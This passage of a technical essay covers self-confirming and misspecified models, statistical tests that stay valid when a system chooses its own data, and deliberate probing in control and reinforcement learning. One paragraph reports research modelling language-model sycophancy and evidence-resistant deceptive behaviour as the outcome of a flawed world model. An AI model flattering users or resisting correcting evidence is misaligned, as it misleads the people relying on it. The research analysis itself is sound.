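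Fudenberg and Levine describe learning in the pessimistic case as all or nothing, because a learner willing to experiment is very likely to find the truth. The first row shows a weaker result. Under their stopping rule, this learner gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes. Even though the new option succeeds 60% of the time, this happens at some point in about two thirds of runs. The learner then returns to the status quo for good, so a few unlucky draws make its false belief permanent, as in the pump example.

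### When patience or experiments remove the error

Experimenting has an option value because a learner who finds something better can keep using it, and patient learners give this value more weight. Fudenberg and Levine review results showing that if players experiment infinitely often in the situations they reach, play cannot settle on an outcome that depends on false beliefs about a single departure from the usual path.

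False beliefs about situations two or more steps away from the usual path can persist even as players become almost perfectly patient, because players reach those situations too rarely for experiments there to be worthwhile. A planner has the same difficulty with a plan whose benefit comes only after two unusual actions in a row, if the first one looks bad by itself.

A Bayesian learner who thinks the world is stationary will also stop experimenting eventually, because the expected benefit of another trial falls towards zero. If the world may change, the learner has a reason to keep experimenting.

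Small experiments can mislead as well. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that decides whether two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, all the investment goes to the other, and the agency's data show that a country without monopolies gets nothing. If both countries refused, investors would have no better alternative, and welfare per country would be 4, compared with 3 when both grant monopolies. The agency can't learn this from data in which only one country refuses at a time. Fudenberg and Levine expect mistakes to disappear more easily when many small variations are cheap and payoffs change smoothly, as when a firm adjusts its prices.

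Prior knowledge can replace experiments. If the agency knew what investors earn under each policy, it could work out how they would respond. An engineer who knows from the jacket's specifications that *b* is 1.0 can add the measured factor of 0.4 and conclude that *a* is 1.4.

### Inflation policy

A government that believes low inflation causes high unemployment may keep inflation high and never find out that it is wrong. In Fudenberg and Levine's simple version, a policy maker gets 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment is low under either policy, so low inflation is the best choice, giving 3 points. A policy maker who wrongly believes that low inflation would bring high unemployment expects only 1 point from it, and so stays with high inflation, which gives 2 points by the stated payoffs (the article says 1, apparently a slip).

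A model from Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* is closer to real policy data. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a compact form. Unemployment depends only on *surprise* inflation, the difference between actual inflation and what the public expected:

unemployment = u* − λ (inflation − expected inflation) + noise

The government thinks inflation itself lowers unemployment. It fits a straight line that predicts unemployment from inflation, and sets policy to keep the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation small.

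If *u\** = 5%, λ = 0.5, and the public expects the government's chosen policy, inflation settles at 2.5%. Unemployment then averages 5%, the same as it would with no inflation. Random shocks keep moving inflation around 2.5%, and unemployment falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation, just as the government's line predicts. The line fits every month on record, with plenty of variation in inflation. But all of that variation comes from surprises, so it provides no information about the effect of a change that the public expects.

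According to the line, zero inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25%. If the government tried it and the public was slow to adjust its expectations, unemployment would rise to 6.25% at first and return to 5% only once the public had adjusted. A short experiment would therefore strengthen the government's belief in the wrong model.

The self-confirming version has had mixed success in explaining American history. Fudenberg and Levine report that Sargent, Williams and Zha argued that it explains neither why inflation accelerated in the 1970s nor why it fell in the 1980s. These three preferred a model in which the government starts with a wrong belief and corrects it as data accumulate.

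### When no available model is right

In the cases so far, some candidate model was true or at least matched the truth under the policy in use. Often, though, every model the system can represent is wrong, as when an engineer fits a linear model to a strongly nonlinear plant. Esponda and Pouzo call such an agent's model misspecified. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium they define for this case, the agent's policy is optimal given its belief, and its belief contains only the candidates that come closest to the data the policy generates.

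They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the predicted one. It is zero only if the two distributions match. The total for a candidate θ weights each action *x* by the share of time σ(x) that the policy takes it:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × E[ ln( Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x) ) ]

Here *Q* is the true distribution of the outcome *y*, and *Qθ* is the candidate model's. An action that the policy never takes has weight zero, so errors in predicting its outcome don't count. Researchers who study predictions that alter their own outcomes use a similar fixed point, called performative stability.

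In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist charges a price of either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The monopolist assumes that average sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, both outside the ranges the monopolist allows.

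If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. It correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10. That would bring in revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist raises the price, and sells only 2. If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits the data predicts more revenue at 2. Neither price alone is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3.

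| | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of periods | 35/36 | 1/36 |
| Predicted average sales | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| True average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Predicted average revenue | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| True average revenue | 68 | 20 |

The monopolist tries both prices forever, and the belief stays wrong. More experimentation would change which wrong line fits best, but it could not lead to the true one. A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a taxpayer who wrongly believes the marginal tax rate is constant still chooses the best level of effort, because the fitted rate equals the true average marginal rate at that level.

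### What a test can find in each case

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the true model is among the candidates, a model in a Berk-Nash equilibrium matches it exactly for every action the policy takes. The equilibrium is then self-confirming, and a test on data from the current policy rejects the equilibrium model no more often than it would reject the true one. If the true model is not among the candidates, the best-fitting model may be wrong about actions the policy takes, and a test of absolute fit can detect this.

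The monopolist's model fails such a test quickly. At the low price, it underestimates average sales by 0.67, while the standard error of a 100-period average is only 0.1. Its mean squared prediction error over both prices is about 2.04, but would be 1 if the model were correct.

Two other checks would miss the problem. An analyst who only compares the monopolist's candidate lines with each other will find that this one fits best. An analyst who checks average revenue will also find nothing wrong, because the model's prediction and the true average over the 36 periods are both 66.7. They match because the best-fitting slope makes the errors cancel when each is multiplied by its price.

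A misspecified model can also pass every test. The government in Sargent's model has the wrong theory of unemployment, but the straight line it fits exactly matches the data as long as the public's expectations don't change. Esponda and Pouzo therefore classify that case as correctly specified "despite appearances".

If the model fails the test on data from the current policy, the engineer needs a richer set of models, and exploring new actions will not be enough. If the model passes, it may be correct or self-confirming, and only different actions or outside knowledge can show which.

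Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down as players learn, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle. Their main theorem assumes that players consider only the current period's payoff. An extension covers forward-looking players, provided that all the best-fitting models make the same predictions for the actions in use.

### Recent work that combines the two ideas

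*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, considers players who suspect that all their models are wrong. In Formenti's equilibrium, each player best responds to a set of conjectures that feedback from equilibrium play cannot falsify, while guarding against the possibility that none of them is correct. He proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria. Making players more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect on that set.

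The result about feedback suggests that an extra measurement could expose a false model without a change in policy. In the reactor, a sensor that measured the heat from the reaction itself would show that *a* is larger than the engineer thinks, even with the gain fixed at 1.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the economists' framework to AI agents. Xu and colleagues model sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong, as optimal behaviour under a world model that doesn't distinguish approval from accuracy. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a broader concept than equilibrium that also covers behaviour that never settles. To find the actions that can persist, one starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that would not be justified by any belief the system could learn from the remaining actions. They argue that a system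 is guaranteed to be safe only if every action left at the end is safe. They report that experiments on six families of language models agree with their predictions.

The theorem behind this procedure assumes an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or something close to it, and in the long run acts optimally on them. Whether a trained language model does this is an empirical question, and behaviour that matches the predictions could have other causes. Xu and colleagues also describe the misspecified agent as trapped in a self-confirming equilibrium, and some deceptive behaviour as robust to all objective evidence. In Esponda and Pouzo's terms, that robustness can come from the agent's limited set of models rather than from the data, so an outside tester with a better set of models may be able to find the error in the same records.

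## Do statistical tests stay valid when the system chooses its own data?

An engineer can build a test whose false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit whatever policy produced the data, though the policy still determines the test's power. Many ordinary tests don't guarantee a limit on false alarms, because their formulas assume that the choice of inputs and the number of observations didn't depend on earlier outcomes.

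### A test that stays valid under any policy

The test needs a model that gives a probability for every possible next state, given the full history and the action. The engineer also picks an alternative model. After each step, she divides the probability that the alternative gave to the observed state by the probability that the tested model gave to it, and multiplies the ratio into a running product.

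Suppose the engineer tests the wrong model of the pump that a program runs slow or fast. This model gives a clear pump a 50% chance of still being clear after an hour at fast speed, while her alternative gives it 90%. The product starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each time the pump stays clear, or by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it clogs. After six clear hours in a row, it reaches about 34. If the tested model were right, the two factors would be equally likely and would average exactly 1.

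This holds in general. Let *h* be the history up to now, *a* the action, *p* the tested model and *q* the alternative. If the tested model is right, the expected ratio at the next step is

Σ p(s'|h,a) × q(s'|h,a) / p(s'|h,a) = Σ q(s'|h,a) = 1

where the sums run over the possible next states. (If *q* allows states that *p* rules out, the total is below 1, which does no harm.) The result is the same for every action, so it doesn't matter how the policy picked *a*, as long as it did so before *s'* occurred. The expected value of the product after the next step therefore equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and this one starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

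Jean Ville showed in 1939 how rarely such a sequence becomes large:

P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the engineer stops when the product first reaches 1/α, or at hour *n* if it hasn't done so by then. Stopping early can't change the average of a martingale, so the product still averages 1 when she stops. If it reached 1/α with probability ρ, the average would be at least ρ/α, so ρ can't exceed α. Since this holds for every *n*, it holds for a log of unlimited length. An engineer who rejects the model when the product reaches 20 will therefore reject a correct model at most 5% of the time, even if she checks after every step.

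Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the product as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the model at the model's odds. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) shows conversely that every nonnegative martingale is implicitly a likelihood ratio. An engineer who wants to monitor a single, fully specified model continuously therefore loses nothing by using only likelihood ratios.

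The guarantee holds only if the model's whole probability statement is correct, including its description of the noise. If the engineer has the right *a* and *b* for the room but treats persistent wind as independent from hour to hour, the test can correctly reject her model. The test may reject a correct transition mechanism if the policy uses information about the next state that the log omits, such as a forecast of a cold front. Adding the forecast to the log and to the model's inputs fixes this.

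### How much evidence a policy produces

The logarithm of the product adds up from step to step, so its average growth measures how quickly evidence accumulates. If the alternative is the true mechanism, the expected growth per step is

Σ d(s,a) × D(s,a)

where *d(s,a)* is the share of time that the system spends in state *s* taking action *a*, and *D(s,a)* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth there. This is the same policy-weighted divergence that Esponda and Pouzo use to decide which wrong model fits best. If the alternative is itself wrong, its own average divergence from the truth comes off the total, so a poor alternative can give no evidence against a bad model.

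For a self-confirming model, *D(s,a)* is zero wherever *d(s,a)* is positive. At slow speed, the pump's two models agree, so the product never changes. At fast speed, the product's logarithm grows on average by 0.37 in an hour that starts with the pump clear and 0.58 in an hour that starts with it clogged. The pump is clear 87.5% of the time, so the overall average is about 0.39 an hour, and the logarithm reaches the threshold (ln 20, about 3.0) after roughly eight hours.

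The reactor's noise is normally distributed, so the divergence in any hour is the squared difference between the two predictions divided by twice the noise variance. The noise also causes the temperature deviations that make the predictions differ, so the size of the noise cancels out. The table compares the real reactor (*a* = 1.4, *b* = 1.0) with the engineer's model (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5).

| Gain *k* | Expected evidence per hour | Approximate hours to reach 20 |
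|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 1.16 | 0.0034 | 880 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 15 |

Even if the engineer happened to switch to 1.16, the best gain for the real reactor, the test would take about five weeks to reject her model. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) notes that, when one fixed distribution is tested against another, this waiting time, ln(1/α) divided by the divergence, is of the same order as the shortest possible for any test with the same false-alarm rate. A better statistic therefore can't shorten the wait much; that would take different actions or additional measurements.

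The engineer can also run the test on every candidate model at once and keep the ones whose product hasn't reached 1/α. The surviving set is a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − α it contains the true model at every moment. For the heater at a fixed gain of 0.4, the surviving models form a strip around the line *a* − 0.4*b* = 0.7. As the log grows, the strip gets thinner but not shorter.

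### Why ordinary standard errors fail

The usual test of a regression coefficient divides the estimate's error by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei proved in 1982 that this test remains correct in large samples of adaptively collected data if a stability condition holds. For a two-option bandit, the condition is that one can predict before the experiment how often the learner will choose each option, at least in the long run (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020, *Inference for Batched Bandits*). A fixed controller that keeps a room stable meets the general version of this condition because the averages in a long log approach fixed values.

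Standard tests can fail when a policy learns from the data it collects. If two options are equally good, early luck decides which one the learner favours. It might choose the left option 90% of the time in one run and the right option 90% of the time in another. The precision of the estimates then varies from run to run and depends on the estimation errors themselves. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this case, the usual z-statistic isn't normal even in unlimited samples for three common learning rules. They find similar errors in finite samples when the options differ only slightly. Many comparisons between policies involve such small differences, because a competent learner has already dropped the options that are clearly worse.

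Adaptive sampling also biases averages. Suppose a program tries a new setting that works half the time. It stops if the first trial fails and runs one more if the first succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0 in half of all runs, 1 in a quarter and 0.5 in a quarter, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The bias arises because a second trial can correct a lucky first result, but the program never runs one after an unlucky result.

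The likelihood-ratio test remains valid on these records. If the engineer tests the correct rate of 0.5 against an alternative of 0.25, the product of the likelihood ratios ends at 1.5 in runs consisting of a single failure, at 0.25 after two successes, and at 0.75 after a success and a failure. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of the bias for UCB1, a rule that picks the option with the highest average so far plus a bonus for options it has tried less. The bias is negligible for a single best option, but for options tied for best it shrinks very slowly relative to the standard error. With three tied options and 1,000 steps, the leading terms of their formula give a false-alarm rate of 6.8% for a nominal 5% test of whether the payoff is lower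 than claimed. After 10,000 steps the rate is still 6.6%. A test for payoffs *higher* than claimed raises too few false alarms, and in a two-sided test the errors cancel to first order.

Wrong world models that survive testing on data from their own policy tend to be pessimistic about the actions that the policy avoids, and the averages recorded for rarely tried actions also tend to be too low.

Zhang and colleagues list UCB among the rules that produce non-normal estimates, while Wang, Chen and Lu treat it as stable. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that updates only between a fixed number of large batches, whereas UCB1 updates after every observation.

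Standard errors can also be wrong because the fitted model has the wrong form. With independent data, a well-known correction makes them valid for the best-fitting model of that form. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that no equivalent exists for adaptive data, where even the best-fitting model is hard to define. When the monopolist fits a straight line to sales, for example, the best line depends on how often he charges each price.

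### Tests that assume independent observations

Successive states depend on each other even when the model is perfect. Suppose an engineer tests whether the room's average temperature equals its target, using 100 hourly readings and a formula for independent data. At a gain of 0.4, 70% of each deviation carries over into the next hour, so the average of the readings varies far more than it would if they were independent. A test designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time then rejects it about 40% of the time. The errors of a correct model's one-step-ahead predictions are independent, so a test based on them avoids this problem.

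Some newer monitoring tools also make assumptions that closed-loop data violate. A conformal test martingale ranks each new prediction error among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks won't be uniformly distributed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, note that this method assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, and so can raise an alarm after a harmless shift. Ville's inequality limits false alarms only when the data are exchangeable. If an owner raises the heater's gain, the data can stop being exchangeable while the world model remains correct. Prinster and colleagues reweight the observations to allow for some shifts.

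### A simulation with a learning policy

In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) ran adaptive experiments in three university courses. In one course, the algorithm gave 60 of 68 students the same kind of help and gave the other two kinds to only two and six students. They then measured false-positive and false-negative rates by simulating experiments with two options and 785 participants, 5,000 times for each setting. Either both options succeeded 50% of the time, or one succeeded 55% of the time and the other 45%.

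They compared three ways of assigning participants: a coin toss, Thompson sampling (which picks each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best), and epsilon-greedy (which here picked the option with the better record 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random). Every test had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The table lists the false-alarm rate and then power, both in percent.

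| Test | Coin toss | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald test (ordinary z-test) | 5.0 / 81.2 | 13.4 / 56.2 | 6.3 / 39.2 |
| Welch's t-test | 5.0 / 81.2 | 11.9 / 52.4 | 5.4 / 36.8 |
| Wald test, reweighted | not reported | 11.0 / 35.9 | not reported |
| Wald test, cutoff simulated for Thompson sampling | not reported | 4.5 / 17.4 | not reported |

Thompson sampling made the ordinary test worse in both respects. If one option did badly early by chance, the algorithm stopped choosing it, so its average stayed too low. If one option really was worse, the algorithm collected too few observations of it to establish the difference.

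The reweighted test divides each outcome by the algorithm's probability of choosing that option. This reduced the bias but increased the variance, so the false-alarm rate remained at 11%. Reweighting also requires a policy that could have chosen any option at every step, which rules out a controller that computes one output from each temperature. The test in the last row uses a cutoff taken from simulations of the algorithm with equal options. It controls false alarms but detects the difference only one time in six. Zhang and colleagues warn that such cutoffs depend on unknown quantities, such as the true payoffs and the noise level, so an engineer can't look them up for a real experiment.

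For data that arrive in batches, Zhang and colleagues propose computing the difference in average payoff between the options separately for each batch. They standardize each difference and then combine them. Because the policy's probabilities are fixed within a batch, the combined statistic approaches a normal distribution as the batches grow, even if the options have the same average payoff. The method also works when payoffs drift over time, as long as the difference between the options stays constant. Like reweighting, it requires the policy to keep trying both options.

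### Refitting a model on the data used to test it

Fitting the alternative to the whole log and then computing the likelihood ratio on the same log produces too many false alarms, because a flexible alternative always fits the noise a little better than the tested model does. With ten free parameters, normal noise of known size and ordinary independent data, the ratio exceeds 20 in 82% of cases even when the tested model is correct.

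The remedy is to predict each step with an alternative fitted only to the steps before it. The proof above still applies, because it requires only that the engineer fix *q* before the next state occurs. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) states this for any rule that chooses bets from past data. The fitted alternative shouldn't give any possible outcome a probability of zero. If the pump has run fast for five hours without clogging, a plain frequency estimate gives clogging a probability of zero, and the first clog sets the product to zero permanently. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate slightly, for instance by adding an imaginary observation of each outcome.

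A system that updates its world model every night and then checks it against the same day's log will tend to find smaller errors than it would on new data, because the model has already been fitted to that log. Freezing the model during the test avoids this, as does scoring each version only on predictions it made before the outcome.

Sometimes the engineer wants to test a family of models, such as all linear equations for the room. She can then put the family's best fit to the entire log in the denominator, while the numerator still uses only past data. If the family contains the true model, the best fit gives the log at least as high a probability as the true model does. This ratio therefore can't exceed the ratio against the true model, which reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Ramdas and colleagues call this universal inference. It is valid under any policy, but it is conservative,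 which reduces its power.

### Choosing when to test

People often test when something looks wrong, or keep collecting data until a result appears. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An ordinary test repeated for long enough will eventually reject a correct model. Looking only at the worst stretch of data causes the same problem. If an engineer tests each of 30 days separately at 5%, a correct model will fail on at least one day in 79% of months.

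A test based on the running product stays valid whenever the engineer stops, because Ville's inequality covers all stopping times, but not if she chooses the starting point after seeing the outcomes. She can instead start each new test with data recorded after her decision and give each successive test a smaller share of the 5%, such as 2.5%, then 1.25%. Or she can divide the initial unit of wealth in advance among tests that start on different days. With 365 equal shares, one day's test alone has to multiply its stake by 7,300 to bring the total to 20, which requires about three times as much evidence as a single test would need.

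The engineer may also skip steps, as long as she decides to before seeing their outcomes. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which every item has an automatic score and a person audits some of them. The choice of what to audit may depend on all past data and the current score, but not on the audit's result. A plant could use the same rule to choose when to order laboratory measurements. An operator who deletes hours from the log as "sensor faults" because the readings looked wrong breaks this rule.

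Continuous monitoring reduces power somewhat. In the room example, with noise of 0.2 degrees and a model that predicts 0.06 degrees too warm, the best one-sided test run once, after 100 hours, detects the error 91% of the time. The likelihood-ratio test against exactly that error detects it by hour 100 about 80% of the time, but it can keep running under the same 5% limit and reaches about 96% by hour 200. The loss of power is larger if the engineer has to learn the alternative from the data. Zhang and colleagues found that a general-purpose martingale bound, which holds under any adaptive sampling, had much lower power than methods based on normal approximations.

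A test that never stops will also eventually reject models whose errors are too small to matter. In the same room, a constant error of a hundredth of a degree adds about 0.00125 to the logarithm of the product each hour if the alternative includes that error, so the test rejects the model after about 100 days. An engineer who can tolerate errors of that size should test the set of all models within her tolerance, and reject the set only when the product against every model in it has reached 1/α.

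## What must a system do on purpose to keep its model testable?

While the reactor's gain stays at 1, the evidence against its self-confirming model doesn't grow, whichever test the engineer uses. To produce evidence, the system has to act differently occasionally, although its own model gives it no reason to. Such probing disturbs normal operation, and an engineer who doesn't know whether the model is right can't be sure that a probe is harmless.

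### Dual control

In dual control, a system chooses its actions both to reach its goal and to reduce uncertainty about its own dynamics. The term goes back to a 1961 article by A. Feldbaum. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, sort existing approaches by how they collect information. Some run a separate learning phase before the mission. Others learn passively from the data the mission produces, which in the reactor would never correct the error. Many add a term to the objective that rewards informative actions, and the designer must choose its weight. Naveed and colleagues note that too large a weight can make the mission inefficient, while too small a weight suppresses learning.

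Even with such a term, the system may not vary its inputs enough. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, point out that the information about some combination of parameters may stop growing, so the uncertainty about that combination never disappears. They therefore add a small random perturbation to every input and prove that, under suitable conditions on the perturbation, the uncertainty about all parameters shrinks to zero with high probability.

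### Persistent excitation

Engineers have a standard condition for inputs that vary enough. Each hourly prediction for the reactor uses two numbers, *x* and *u*. The inputs are persistently exciting if there is a window length *T* and a positive number α such that, in every window of *T* hours,

Σ (v₁ x + v₂ u)² ≥ α for all v₁, v₂ with v₁² + v₂² = 1

Naveed and colleagues write the condition for continuous time, with an integral, and add an upper limit. Each pair (v₁, v₂) represents one possible joint error in the estimates of *a* and *b*, and the sum measures how much the window's data could reveal about that error.

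The engineer's model understates both *a* and *b* by 0.5, which corresponds to v₁ = v₂ = 1/√2. Under the controller u = −x, the sum for this pair is zero in every window. If the system adds a random amount *d* each hour, so that u = −x + d, the sum becomes half the total of the squared *d*. All the information about this error comes from these probes, however much the noise moves the temperature.

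Finite excitation is a weaker condition than persistent excitation because it requires enough information only once, over all the data stored so far. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines both conditions and assumes that the unknown parameters stay constant throughout the mission, so one informative batch of data is enough. If the reactor may change later, the engineer needs persistent excitation, because old data contain no information about a new change.

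### The price of probing the reactor

With the probe added, the real reactor's next temperature is 0.4x + d plus noise, while the model predicts 0.4x + 0.5d. Apart from noise, the two differ by 0.5d, so by the evidence formula for normally distributed noise, the expected evidence per hour is 0.125 × Var(d)/Var(e). To limit false alarms to one in a thousand, the engineer needs the logarithm of her running product to reach ln 1000, or about 6.9.

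The table compares two probe sizes with the alternative of changing the gain. The running cost, which the engineer set out to minimize, is the long-run average of 3.2x² + u².

| Departure from normal operation | Evidence per hour | Hours to reach 1,000 | Temperature variance | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with 0.1 of the noise's standard deviation | 0.00125 | 5,500 | +1% | +1.2% |
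| Probe with 0.5 of the noise's standard deviation | 0.031 | 220 | +25% | +30% |
| Gain of 0.8, no probe | 0.0078 | 880 | +31% | +20% |
| Gain of 1.2, no probe | 0.0052 | 1,330 | −12% | −3% |

The small probe needs about seven and a half months and the larger one nine days. Evidence and extra cost are both proportional to Var(d), so either test adds as much cost in total as 66 hours of normal running. The choice between them depends on whether the reactor will stay the same for months, as the small probe requires, and whether the product can tolerate the larger probe's temperature swings.

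Lowering the gain to 0.8 is worse than using the larger probe. It makes the temperature vary more and costs as much as 177 hours of normal running. It also takes four times as long, because the two predictions then differ by only 0.1x and the controller keeps *x* small. Raising the gain to 1.2 would both produce evidence and save money, because the best gain for the real reactor is about 1.16. The engineer couldn't have known about the saving, since her model predicts that the cost would rise by 2%.

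An engineer can also switch between whole policies at random, which matters more when other agents react to the policy.

### Dormant changes

Probing after a model has passed its tests is still worthwhile, because the world may have changed since then without leaving a trace. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define such a dormant change formally. Let P(T) be the probability distribution of everything recorded up to time *T* under the current policy. A change at time τ is dormant under that policy if

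P(T) with the change = P(T) without it, for every T from τ until the next task begins

An example is the reactor's drift at a gain of 1, which no test on the log can detect.

Nguyen and Huynh study a more ordinary case, in which the policy leaves some mechanism idle. Suppose the reactor has an emergency cooling valve that the controller never opens, and corrosion cuts its flow to a third. The log looks the same as before until somebody needs the valve. In Nguyen and Huynh's formulation, an agent has a limited number of probes before it learns its next task. For every possible task, it must then either offer a policy with a lower bound on the return (the total reward) or abstain and use a fallback.

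The procedure begins with matched probes, each of which excites one mechanism. The agent predicts the response for a healthy mechanism and for one with a known fault, such as retaining only 35% of its effect. It then measures how far the observed response is from the healthy prediction toward the faulty one. If briefly opening the valve should cool the reactor by 2 degrees when the mechanism is healthy and by 0.7 degrees when it retains 35% of its effect, an observed cooling of 1.35 degrees is halfway between the two predictions.

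To locate the fault, the agent sorts these scores into a few categories. It then applies Bayes' rule, using calibration data on how often each category occurs with a healthy mechanism and with each fault, to compute the probability that each mechanism has failed. For its next probe, the agent picks the one that should reduce expected loss the most relative to the resources it uses.

The same response shows how severe the fault is. A cooling of 1.35 degrees instead of 2 suggests that the valve retains 67.5% of its effect. The agent uses this number only if the score's category is more probable with a fault than without one, which keeps noise in a healthy valve from producing a confident estimate of damage. Nguyen and Huynh prove that errors in the severity model can't distort the diagnosis, because the severity estimate never affects the probabilities for the fault's location.

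In the recovery stage, the agent may use a few more probes, then scales up its commands to compensate for the lost effect. The scaling factor that minimizes the expected squared mismatch between the intended and actual effect is E[g]/E[g²], where *g* is the share of its effect that the mechanism retains. If the valve is equally likely to retain 100% or 50%, the factor is 0.75/0.625 = 1.2.

Finally, the agent predicts the return on each task, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and computes

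L = μ − σ √((1 − α)/α)

where α is the tolerated probability that the return falls below *L*. For α = 10%, the bound lies three standard deviations below the mean. If *L* is lower than the required minimum, the agent abstains.

Nguyen and Huynh tested the procedure in simulation against seven alternatives, most of them adapted from published methods. With two recovery probes, it detected 75.6% of the faults, compared with 59.5% for the next best method. Detection ranged from 16.5% for a simulated humanoid to 99.5% for a swimmer, and the procedure achieved the highest return on four of the six robots. Its advantage was largest for severe faults. When an actuator retained 20% of its effect, its average return was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. For mild faults, the responses were too small to distinguish from noise, and the advantage disappeared.

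The certificates were less convincing. The violation rate in the comparison above was 15.4%, only slightly below the best alternative's 16.7%. In a test with fault severities absent from the calibration data, it was 26.7%, even though the agent abstained 64% of the time. The bound holds only if the agent's probability model is calibrated, and these figures suggest it often wasn't.

The procedure also assumes that at most one mechanism changes, and that it can only lose effectiveness, down to a known minimum. None of the agent's hypotheses covers a failing power supply that weakens two valves at once, or drift in the reactor itself, which changes *a* rather than the strength of an actuator. Since the agent compares each response with what its model predicts for a healthy mechanism, a model that was wrong about the valve from the start could make a healthy valve look faulty.

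### Scheduled random episodes

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) doesn't need a list of possible faults. Its learner plays many short episodes in an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the rewards and transition probabilities change abruptly at unknown times. A good learner gradually stops trying actions that look worse, so it would not detect a change in their rewards or transition probabilities.

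DARLING is a wrapper that runs any such learner and, at regular intervals, takes over for one episode and picks every action uniformly at random. The data from these episodes go only to a change detector, never to the learner. For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, the detector records the sequence of rewards and, for each possible next state, a sequence of ones and zeros showing whether that state followed. If the detector raises an alarm on any of these sequences, DARLING resets the learner and clears the records.

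The random policy never adapts, so each sequence consists of independent draws with a constant probability until the environment changes. The detector therefore avoids the bias that a learning policy causes in ordinary averages.

Gerogiannis and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward lost compared with playing the best policy in every episode. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode, *T* episodes and *N* changes, they prove that DARLING's regret grows no faster than

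√(S A H³ N T)

apart from logarithmic factors, provided that the learner inside it is itself near-optimal for an unchanging environment. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Four times as many episodes with the same number of changes therefore only double the loss, so the loss per episode halves.

MASTER, the leading earlier method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes, raises an alarm when the learner performs worse than the theory allows in an unchanging environment. It doesn't test the transition probabilities directly. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that, with finitely many states, this detector can't trigger until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes have passed, which would take more than 400 million years at a thousand episodes a second. They also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound and know of no way to fix it.

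DARLING's guarantee has demanding conditions. Random actions must reach every state at every step with some minimum probability, and successive changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect its samples. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, DARLING schedules about one random episode in 2,600 at the start, if the logarithm in its formula is natural. Even if random play reaches all ten states equally often, it samples a given state and action at a given step only once in roughly 100,000 episodes, twice the length of the run.

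DARLING earned more reward than any other method on all ten benchmarks in Gerogiannis and colleagues' experiments, which ran for 50,000 episodes with up to 659 changes on average. They say that almost all of these experiments violate the theorem's conditions. At the highest rate, about one change every 76 episodes, a schedule like the one above would leave most stable periods with no random episodes. The high scores may therefore come more from the learner inside DARLING than from its detector.

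Random actions also rarely reach remote states. If a state can be reached only by one particular sequence of six actions, with four to choose from at each step, random play reaches it on average once in 4,096 episodes.

### Inputs designed to separate two models

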